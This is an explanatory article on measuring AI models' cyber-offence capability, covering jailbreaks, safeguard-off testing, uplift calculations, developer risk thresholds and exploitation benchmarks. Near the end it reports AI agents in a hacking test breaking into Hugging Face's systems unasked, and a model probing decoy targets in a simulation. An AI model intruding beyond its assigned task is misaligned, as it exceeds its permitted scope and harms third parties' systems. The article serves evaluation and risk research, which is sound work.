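# Evaluating the Cyber Capability of AI Models and Judging Whether a Discovered Flaw Is Minor or Reproducible at Scale

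## What is being judged when an AI model reveals a flaw

AI models that write software can also attack it. Given a program's code, or just a connection to a running system, a current model can look for weaknesses, check whether they are real and write code that exploits them. Evaluating a model's cyber capability means measuring how well it does this work and then deciding how much the result matters. Most arguments start at the second step. When a company announces that its model has found a flaw, or a researcher announces a way around the model's protections, one expert calls the finding trivial and another calls it an emergency, often because they are answering different questions.

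The people involved also have different stakes in the answer:

- AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the models, test them before release and sell access to them, so they have a commercial interest in the findings they publish.
- AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and tests models from several developers.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work for the US government.
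- Irregular is a private company that runs models against hacking tasks, sometimes together with the developer, as it did with OpenAI for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.
- Software maintainers look after the programs in which models find flaws. They check the reports and write the fixes.

### From a weakness to an attack

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that could let someone make it do what it should not. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, points out that a vulnerability causes harm only when an attacker has a way to reach it and the ability to exploit it. Turning a vulnerability into harm involves several tasks, and a model can be good at some and poor at the rest.

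Somebody has to find the weakness, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of searching a program for lines that could corrupt the computer's memory. One such flaw is a buffer overflow, where the program writes more data than its reserved space can hold. If the maintainers do not yet know about the weakness, it is a zero-day and has no fix.

Somebody then has to confirm the flaw, because a suspicious line may be harmless if another part of the program blocks the dangerous input. A false positive is a reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one, and each takes up a maintainer's time. Curl, a code library for transferring data, is among the most heavily audited in the world. Epoch AI notes that when curl's maintainers reviewed what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found there, they counted one low-severity vulnerability and four false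 positives.

An exploit is the working code or steps that use a vulnerability to gain an unauthorised effect, and it can succeed to different degrees. Crashing a program is fairly easy. Reading and writing its memory at will is harder, and arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any commands they like, is harder still. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and records how far it gets in exploiting them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) used the test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41, while the strongest models averaged 20. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, although OpenAI was worried enough about contamination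 (a model having met the answers in training) to build a second set from newer vulnerabilities.

One exploit usually gives an attacker one foothold, and the valuable data is somewhere else on the network. Capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, do not test whether it can get from that foothold to the data. Even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, as AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

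Kimi K3 finished the same range once in ten attempts, though it never reached code execution on ExploitBench. These results are compatible because the range is weakly defended and contains a deliberate route through it, so persistence and ordinary technique help a lot. But the claim "this model can hack" is too coarse to test.

### Two things called a flaw

Models have weaknesses of their own, including jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its developer's safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse, screen for dangerous use with classifiers (separate AI systems), restrict who gets access, and monitor use afterward. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text unlocks prohibited answers across many different requests. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts.

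People call both things flaws, and official terms do not clearly distinguish them. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, which a jailbreak arguably exploits. CNAS uses "vulnerability" for the disputed jailbreak that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Software bugs and jailbreaks need different repairs. A maintainer's patch fixes a bug for everyone who installs the update. A developer can block a particular jailbreak, but others will remain because the model learned when to refuse from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from examples. Bugs and jailbreaks also cause harm differently. A bug in a payment system is dangerous whoever finds it, whereas a jailbreak does no damage until the model produces something the attacker can use, which may itself be a software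 vulnerability.

When researchers say they jailbroke a model and it found a bug, they are reporting two flaws that need to be judged separately. The bug may be trivial even if the jailbreak unlocks everything else the model can do, or serious even if the jailbreak works only for that one request. The jailbreak may also barely count as one, since Anthropic, in its account of Fable 5's safeguards, treats finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find as low-risk work, much of which it intends to allow.

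### Safeguards off and safeguards on

When a model refuses to write an exploit, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have written one, and the refusal looks the same as a failure in a table of scores. For that reason, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed-weight models they compared with Kimi K3, while the public versions kept theirs. AISI did the same for its hardest range, as it explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the simulated company in every run they completed, but AISI warns that this result does not describe the publicly available versions.

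Tests with safeguards off measure capability. They show what users could do with a model if its safeguards failed or the developer relaxed them for trusted customers. For example, the exploit results that OpenAI published for Astra reflect the access it gives defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which is more than an ordinary account has.

Tests with safeguards on come closer to measuring the risk of the product as sold. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is not a rate of successful attacks, because classifiers and monitoring provide further protection. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much damage an unrefused request could do, so evaluators need tests with safeguards off as well.

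The two measurements are nearly the same for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI noted in its assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, that people who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

A result with safeguards off is also not an upper limit on a model's ability. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports AISI's view that the models might have done better with a bigger budget, a human steering them, or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts). However, the range had automated protection but no security staff to respond, which made it easier to attack than a well-guarded company. The result could therefore understate or overstate what the models would achieve against such a company, and nobody has measured the size of either error.

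### What "minor" runs together

Somebody who calls a flaw minor may be answering any of these questions:

1. Is the flaw real?
2. How much harm could it do?
3. Does the result repeat?
4. Does it extend to other targets?
5. Could the attacker have had it anyway?

A working exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is real. Maintainers saw few false positives from Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI suggests this is partly because a model that is good at writing exploits can use them to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

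Harm depends on where the flaw sits and what surrounds it. Irregular describes three zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found during testing, which are far from equally dangerous. One, in a widely deployed database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another allowed code execution inside a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, the barrier that confines web content, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get out. The third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also alter or delete them. A flaw's rating can also change after discovery, because a bug that is low severity on its own may be more dangerous when an attacker combines it with others. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with early access to Mythos Preview, found that the model could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

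How much it matters that a model can repeat a success depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 attempt out of 10, and the best models in the joint assessment did so in 6 and 7. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it may be useless on a network where a failed attempt sets off an alarm. The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alarms.

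A result that doesn't extend to other targets is often a curiosity rather than a threat. In its draft scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a technique zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability. But the overall rating can still rise if that one output is severe enough, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

The question of what the attacker could have had anyway is about uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves, or how much less it costs, with the model than without it. The baseline, what an attacker can do without the model, changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. The same discovery today would not help them, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

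Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people the model, withholding it from others and comparing their results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these human uplift trials as one of three main methods in the field, alongside automated tests and expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. A result from any of these methods becomes outdated as other models improve. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform on cyber tasks like the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The dispute over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic credits with finding thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, is largely about whether older or cheaper models could have found them too.

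"Anyway" is ambiguous, however. An attacker who would have needed a month and a skilled colleague to do something could have done it anyway in principle, but not in any useful sense. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The NCSC nonetheless called the result "an uplift in capability", because the AI agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

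### Four senses of "reproducible"

The word "reproducible" is as ambiguous as "minor". In its weakest sense, it means that the same model succeeds again on the same target. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in 12 out of 12 runs. That result rules out luck, but it does not establish that the model would get into a differently built network.

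"Reproducible" can also mean that an independent tester gets the same result, which matters most when the first tester is selling the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations be clear and ideally open to inspection. This is reasonable but hard to do for zero-days. Irregular left out the technical details of the flaws Astra found because the flaws may still be present in systems people are using. That was the right decision, but it means most readers can't check the findings until the fixes are out.

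"Reproducible" can also mean that a result carries over to other targets, either because they share the same flaw or because the model can apply the same skill to different flaws. Irregular reproduced the database flaw in several release lines of the same software, so one exploit could threaten many servers. Astra's skill carried over across Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware. It solved 86 of the 226 challenges, each with a different flaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

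Finally, other users may be able to get the result with little skill. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Anthropic said that people with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for serious vulnerabilities and received complete, working exploits overnight. CNAS uses "diffusion" to describe how many people can obtain or repeat a jailbreak technique, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt. A discovery that took experts months can become reproducible in this sense as soon as someone publishes it.

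A flaw that is "reproducible at scale" normally works on many targets and for many people. Twelve successes in twelve attempts on one simulated network do not establish either property.

### A small flaw and a large capability

Suppose a town library books its meeting rooms through a small web program, and a clerk with no security training asks an AI model to look for problems in it. After two hours, at a cost of thirty dollars, the model finds that any logged-in member can see the titles of other members' bookings, and it demonstrates this on a test copy. The harm is slight, since a stranger might learn only that, for example, the chess club meets on Tuesday. The maintainer rates the flaw low and fixes it the following week.

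But the mistake came from a subtle mismatch between two parts of the program, and three professional audits had missed it. The clerk's nephew then gives the same model the same one-line request for forty unrelated programs, and it finds the same kind of mismatch in thirty of them. Some of those programs handle payrolls and medical records. The model's ability to find these flaws is significant, even though the library's flaw is still minor.

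Suppose a different model examines the library's server and reports that the administrator's password is the one printed in the manual. Anyone on the internet could take over the machine and read every borrower's record, so the library should change the password immediately. But free scanners have checked for default passwords for years, so finding this one is no reason to think the model dangerous. Whoever decides whether to release the two models should worry far more about the chess club case, even though the password is the far more serious problem for a maintainer.

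## Decide what would count as meaningful uplift

The judgement that the chess-club model is the more worrying of the two depends on uplift. Uplift is a comparison, and evaluators should ideally choose what to compare, and against what, before running any tests. This is because after seeing the scores, they can nearly always find one comparison that makes a model look frightening and another that makes it look harmless.

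### Success rates and costs

Suppose an attacker succeeds in a fraction p₀ of attempts without the model and p₁ with it. The simplest measure of uplift is the difference:

uplift in success probability = p₁ − p₀

Going from 5% to 30% is an uplift of 25 percentage points.

The alternative is to look at cost. Say each attempt costs c₀ without the model and c₁ with it, counting labour, computing and the expected cost of getting caught. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, so a success costs c/p. Uplift is then the old cost per success divided by the new one:

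uplift in cost per success = (c₀/p₀) ÷ (c₁/p₁)

A ratio of 10 means a success now costs a tenth of what it did, while a ratio below 1 means the model has made success more expensive.

The two measures can disagree even about whether a model helps. Imagine a criminal crew that breaks into small firms and demands money, and two models it might use:

| | Chance of success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Difference | Cost ratio |
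|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 5% | $2,000 | $40,000 | – | – |
| With model A | 4% | $20 | $500 | −1 point | 80 |
| With model B | 30% | $15,000 | $50,000 | +25 points | 0.8 |

With $400,000 to spend, the crew could expect 10 successful break-ins on its own, 8 with model B, and 800 with model A if it can find 20,000 firms to attack. Model A provides this uplift because it costs almost nothing, even though it is slightly worse than the crew at any given break-in. Measuring only success probability would show no uplift from model A. The crew should still prefer model B if it cares about one particular bank and expects a single chance at it.

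Reporting only success rates will therefore miss model A's uplift, and reporting only costs will miss model B's. The cost ratio is also not meaningful for people who would never have succeeded on their own, because their p₀ is zero and their old cost per success is infinite. For them, only the difference in success rates is meaningful.

The total number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used in a search is a poor guide to either measure. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21 and used 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 and used 27 million. The agents that shared information used roughly four times as many tokens in total, but two thirds fewer per vulnerability.

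### Compared with what?

Suppose a novice using a model succeeds in breaking into a mid-sized company's network 25% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) With only a search engine, the same novice succeeds 1% of the time, so the uplift is 24 points. If the novice would otherwise have used another public model and succeeded 22% of the time, the uplift is 3 points. An expert with standard tools already succeeds 60% of the time and reaches 65% with the model. That uplift is only 5 points, but if the model also cuts each attempt from 40 hours to 4, the average work per success falls from about 67 hours to about 6.

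All of these figures are correct. A search engine is the right baseline for measuring how far AI has changed what a novice can do, and a rival model is the right baseline for measuring whether this particular release changes anything. Misunderstandings start when a developer answers one of these questions and a critic thinks the answer is to the other.

Google uses both baselines. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift against a world without generative AI to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. When deciding whether to release that model, Google also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model has similar capabilities and weak safeguards, Google thinks its own release probably adds little risk.

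This is reasonable for a single release, but it fails when every company does it, because small increases add up. If five companies in turn each release a model that gives novices 5 points more than the last one did, novices end up 25 points better off, even though no single release had an uplift above 5 points.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly guards against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that added risk being small, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. In its threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic also gives an example of a frozen baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A frozen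 baseline would stop the ratchet in cyber too, although it is now hard to say what attackers would be doing without any later model.

A baseline of current public models changes quickly. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, told Johnson in August 2026 that mid-priced models had become useful for hacking tasks where they would have got lost six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, said that users can afford to run these models for longer and so "leapfrog the big frontier model". In the terms used above, a low p matters little when c is very low. Any figure for uplift over other public models needs a date and probably needs replacing after six months.

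### The thresholds developers use

AI developers' safety frameworks turn judgements about uplift into thresholds, the points at which a company promises further testing or stronger protection. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) compares their approaches. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company could base its thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. It could also use the likelihood and severity of harm, which matter most but can't be estimated reliably. Most companies have compromised by basing their thresholds on what a model is capable of.

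Two thresholds recur across the frameworks. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack with no human involvement.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by doing the same for the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. (A hardened system is one that its owners have patched and configured to resist attack.) The terms of the Critical level appear in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

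- Zero-day condition: "without human intervention", it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- End-to-end condition: it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when somebody gives it "only a high level desired goal".

The Critical level has no baseline, so a model that meets either condition is Critical even if ten public models already do. The High level comes closer to describing uplift because it refers to bottlenecks that attackers face now. OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in February 2026.

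Google has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets a lower alert threshold, intended to give warning before a model reaches the main one.

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Forum's list of thresholds, accurate as of January, includes a cyber entry for Anthropic, but the entry quotes a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, where it sorts models into tiers of capability. The main policy is meant only for catastrophes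 on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. That may explain why it leaves out cyber offence, though the omission is still odd given that Anthropic developed Mythos Preview.

Other companies differ on who the attacker is. Amazon's threshold covers only the uplift a model gives, beyond other public research and tools, to a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. Microsoft's highest level covers both a low-skilled attacker who can now exploit major vulnerabilities and a well-resourced expert who can now beat hardened targets. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a company network protected by best security practice.

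Nearly all of these are weakened by a vague adjective, such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies have not agreed on what "significant" means, so each developer uses its own judgement. Companies have not agreed on what counts as best-practice security either. The Forum also leaves open how to count uplift that is small for each attacker but reaches thousands of them at once, as with model A. And few frameworks cover highly skilled, well-funded groups in much detail, though these groups can do the most damage even if they may gain less from a model.

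### Which stage of the attack gets cheaper

One way to give "significant" some content is to work out where attackers spend their time and money. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out a method for this at Google DeepMind. It has four steps:

1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. The team started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types.
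2. Split each attack into stages, from scouting the target to carrying out the final aim, and find the bottlenecks. For each stage, ask how much time, labour and specialist knowledge it needs, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.
3. Build tests for the bottleneck stages that measure how far a model reduces those costs compared with people or ordinary tools.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", giving more weight to the attacks that are more common or more serious.

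Suppose an attack takes 100 hours: 10 to scout the target, 70 to develop an exploit, and 20 for everything afterwards. A model that does all the scouting in no time reduces the total to 90 hours. A model that makes exploit development ten times faster reduces it to 37. Exploit development then takes only 7 of the 37 hours, so speeding it up further would hardly help, and the evaluator should test the other stages.

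Rodriguez and colleagues thought evaluators were already testing too few stages. Most tests focused on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and neglected evading detection and keeping access after breaking in.

The team tested only part of the method. They wrote 50 new challenges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since surpassed, solved 12 of them. They measured how often the model succeeded, so the results give p₁ but not c₁ or a human p₀. Success rates are much easier to collect than an attacker's costs, which is probably why published evaluations report so many of them.

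The Forum's members similarly recommend checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a network and attacking hardened targets on its own. They also advise against letting any single result decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Trials with people, and what stands in for them

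A human uplift trial measures uplift directly by giving the model to only some of the participants. What the others get, such as a search engine or existing security tools, sets the baseline.

Such trials become expensive for the attacks that matter most. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the model raises the rate from 1% to 3%, which is also a tripling, the trial needs about 770 people in each group. The attacks that governments worry about resemble the second case because almost nobody can carry them out. Each participant would also need days to attempt one, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results were in.

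Neither of the main assessments in this section measured human performance directly. OpenAI based its rating of GPT-6 Astra on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, and Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini without human users. In work of this kind, somebody estimates how hard a task would be for a person, and the evaluator then checks whether the model can do it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a threshold built this way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the framework as a template for an imaginary developer and does not present it as a recommendation. A model reaches the cyber threshold when it can carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. To check this, the developer would test whether the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a typical expert eight hours.

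The practical test does not quite match the definition because it does not check whether the model costs less than an expert. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $800 for an eight-hour task. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so it is cheaper only if each attempt costs less than $400 (assuming the expert always succeeds). A model could therefore pass the eight-hour test while costing more than the expert.

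Tests of a model on its own also leave out the user. A skilled person may achieve much more by steering the model, and a novice may not notice its mistakes.

### Does GPT-6 Astra fit the Critical threshold?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work involving the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

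The evidence OpenAI published with the rating mostly concerns the zero-day condition. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser. When the browser opened an HTML file, the chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several new vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

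Irregular's assessment seems at first to contradict this. It found that Astra could "consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets", but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's top difficulty class, and its browser exploit in that assessment worked with the sandbox turned off.

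The two findings are compatible. A working exploit proves that the model can produce one, and a failure in a different test, possibly with other tools and another budget, does not rule that out. "Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also be different standards, and neither company defined its term when it announced its results.

The word "many" is harder to satisfy. OpenAI's announcement describes successes against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Irregular's zero-days add breadth by including a database system and a phone, but Irregular did not describe either as hardened. Together, the two sets of results come closer to meeting the zero-day condition than either does alone.

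It is also unclear how well the evidence supports the phrase "without human intervention". Experts led the tests, and OpenAI's announcement does not explain how much they steered the model. Its plain-language summary says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim.

Either condition is enough, so OpenAI did not need to show that Astra also meets the end-to-end condition. The best evidence on that condition came later, when Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest range. But the range had no security staff, and someone would still have to decide whether the model's strategy was "novel".

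So the published evidence is enough to defend the Critical rating but not quite enough to require it. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It also had a commercial reason to avoid the rating, which delayed a product, and one to give it, because it advertised the product's power. With a threshold this vague, the standard OpenAI applied in August, to act once the capability cannot be ruled out, seems better. Rating a model Critical too early causes some delay and annoys legitimate users, but rating it too late could put working exploits for critical systems in the hands of anyone who gets past the safeguards.

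### Do attackers need new vulnerabilities?

According to the Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) points out that most criminals may have little use for them. He argues that opportunistic attackers want easy money and can still get it from years-old flaws that let them run code on other people's machines. He saw good evidence that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks, but no increase in the use of zero-days. Making new vulnerabilities easier to find doesn't help attackers whose attacks don't involve looking for them.

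This is a good argument against counting zero-days as a measure of ordinary crime. But ordinary criminals could still gain a lot from AI, because a model can also make old flaws easier to exploit. Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued misuse in 2025 that included research on publicly reported vulnerabilities, scouting of target organisations and help with malicious scripts. They concluded that AI was giving attackers more speed and scale but had not yet enabled anything disruptive. The uplift that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 also came from attacks on known weaknesses.

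In 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI later built a simulation based on the incident, with decoy targets around the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that agents can carry out an intrusion with nobody directing it. It is weaker evidence of what criminals could do with agents, because a well-funded laboratory was paying for the computing.

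Sanabria's stronger argument is about cost. He complained that the results of a benchmark from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tests whether a model can take over a Windows network unaided, did not include what each attack had cost. He suggested that even a five-figure sum might deter criminals, at least until open-weight models can do the job reliably. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, already completed the whole attack occasionally. An unreliable model that costs little to run is like model A, and its occasional successes may be enough for a criminal with thousands of possible victims.

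Zero-days matter more against organisations that patch promptly, because old flaws no longer work on them. Sanabria's rule of thumb is that attackers do no extra work "unless forced to", and widespread patching would force them. OpenAI's two levels roughly follow this division. The High level requires "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which need not be new, so it covers a model that only automates attacks on neglected systems. The zero-day condition for Critical concerns targets that are already patched. An evaluator worried mainly about ordinary crime should therefore measure the cost of each successful break-in through known flaws, even if the model has never found a new one.

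## Choose tests that match the claim

An evaluator who worries mainly about ordinary crime would not learn much from a test of zero-day discovery. Even a sound test misleads when somebody uses it to support a claim that it doesn't bear on. Evaluators have five main families of test to choose from:

| Family | What the model gets | How it succeeds | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge | A small, self-contained target | It retrieves a hidden string | Whether it can attack a whole network |
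| Reproduction | A real program and a description of a known flaw | It triggers the flaw, usually with a crash | Whether it could do anything with the flaw |
| Exploitation | A known flaw, often with the patch or an input that triggers it | It gains an unauthorised effect, such as running its own code | Whether it could have found the flaw |
| Multi-step scenario | A goal that takes several linked tasks | It carries the attack through to the end | Whether the attack would work outside the scenario |
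| Cyber range | A connection to a simulated network | It reaches a goal deep in the network | Whether it would get past people defending a real one |

### Capture-the-flag challenges

These are the easiest tests to score, since the model either submits the right string or doesn't. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and reports the average success rate at each. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

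That average doesn't show how reliably the model solves each challenge. A model could score 73% by always solving about three quarters of the challenges and never solving the rest, or by solving every challenge on about three attempts in four. The second model is more dangerous because an attacker who keeps retrying would eventually solve every challenge.

Averages can also hide a skill that isn't improving. Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks in three areas. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. In the third area, evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A simple average of the three areas rises from 77% to 84%, even though the evasion score barely changed.

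### Crashing a program and taking it over

Researchers at UC Berkeley released CyberGym in 2025. It contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The model must write an input that triggers a known flaw, and the main measure of success is whether the program crashes. A crash confirms that somebody can reach the flaw, which helps maintainers sort through bug reports. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in the Anthropic post *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that a crash does not establish that an attacker could use the flaw to cause harm.

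Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, therefore score how far a model gets beyond the crash. For each of the 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It then has 300 turns to climb a ladder with five tiers:

1. Run the faulty part of the program.
2. Trigger the flaw.
3. Control memory inside the engine's own sandbox, a barrier within the larger one that confines web content.
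4. Control memory outside that sandbox.
5. Take over what the program does, up to running any code.

The tiers contain 16 capabilities, and software checks each one without a human or AI judge. The engine's normal defences stay on throughout.

In May 2026 the eight public models in the test routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the engine's sandbox, and on just one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. All nine models would have looked similar if the test had stopped at crashes, and nearly all the public ones would have looked equally harmless if it had measured only code execution.

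Cheng and colleagues report a total of 21 for Mythos Preview because they include runs in which the test software prompted the model to use its whole budget. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark team then checked the transcripts.

ExploitBench fits the claim that a model can turn a published patch into an attack on people who have not installed it. It does not test whether the model can find new flaws, because the patch reveals where the flaw is. Even reaching the top tier does not mean controlling the whole computer, and Cheng and colleagues compare it to controlling one browser tab.

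*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. It has two hours to run code it should not be able to run and use that code to fetch a hidden string. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the supplied flaw and not an easier one nearby. University researchers designed the benchmark with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview trials.

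With standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and the other models on 15 or fewer. When the researchers turned the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The first results are evidence that the models can write exploits, but the results with defences on are a better guide to what would happen to software as people run it.

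CVE-Bench has 40 tasks that test exploitation in web applications, and Lee and Brumley cite a best success rate of 13%. Exploiting a web application takes different skills from exploiting a browser engine, so a score on one is weak evidence of ability on the other.

Even two tests of the same engine can give very different percentages. With defences on, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym. The time limits differed, and ExploitBench supplied the patch. The choice of flaws probably matters too, because ExploitGym includes many that automated tools found by feeding the engine random inputs, and Wang and colleagues saw lower success on those than on flaws that people had reported. To interpret a percentage from either benchmark, readers need to know which flaws it includes.

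### Why the highest possible score may be below 100%

Some vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash a program. If a benchmark includes such flaws but counts only code execution as success, no model can score 100%.

ExploitGym has this problem, but its exact size is unknown. Wang and colleagues say some failures may come from flaws that cannot be exploited, and they do not have a working exploit for every task. All their experiments combined, including some six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks, so the highest possible score is at least 27%.

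Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 of the 898 flaws can yield code execution. Mythos Preview's 157 successes would then be 17% of the benchmark but 26% of the flaws where success is possible. A later model that solved all 600 would score 67%, and a reader who did not know about the ceiling would think it could still solve another third of the benchmark. Scores would also level off as models approached 67%, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress.

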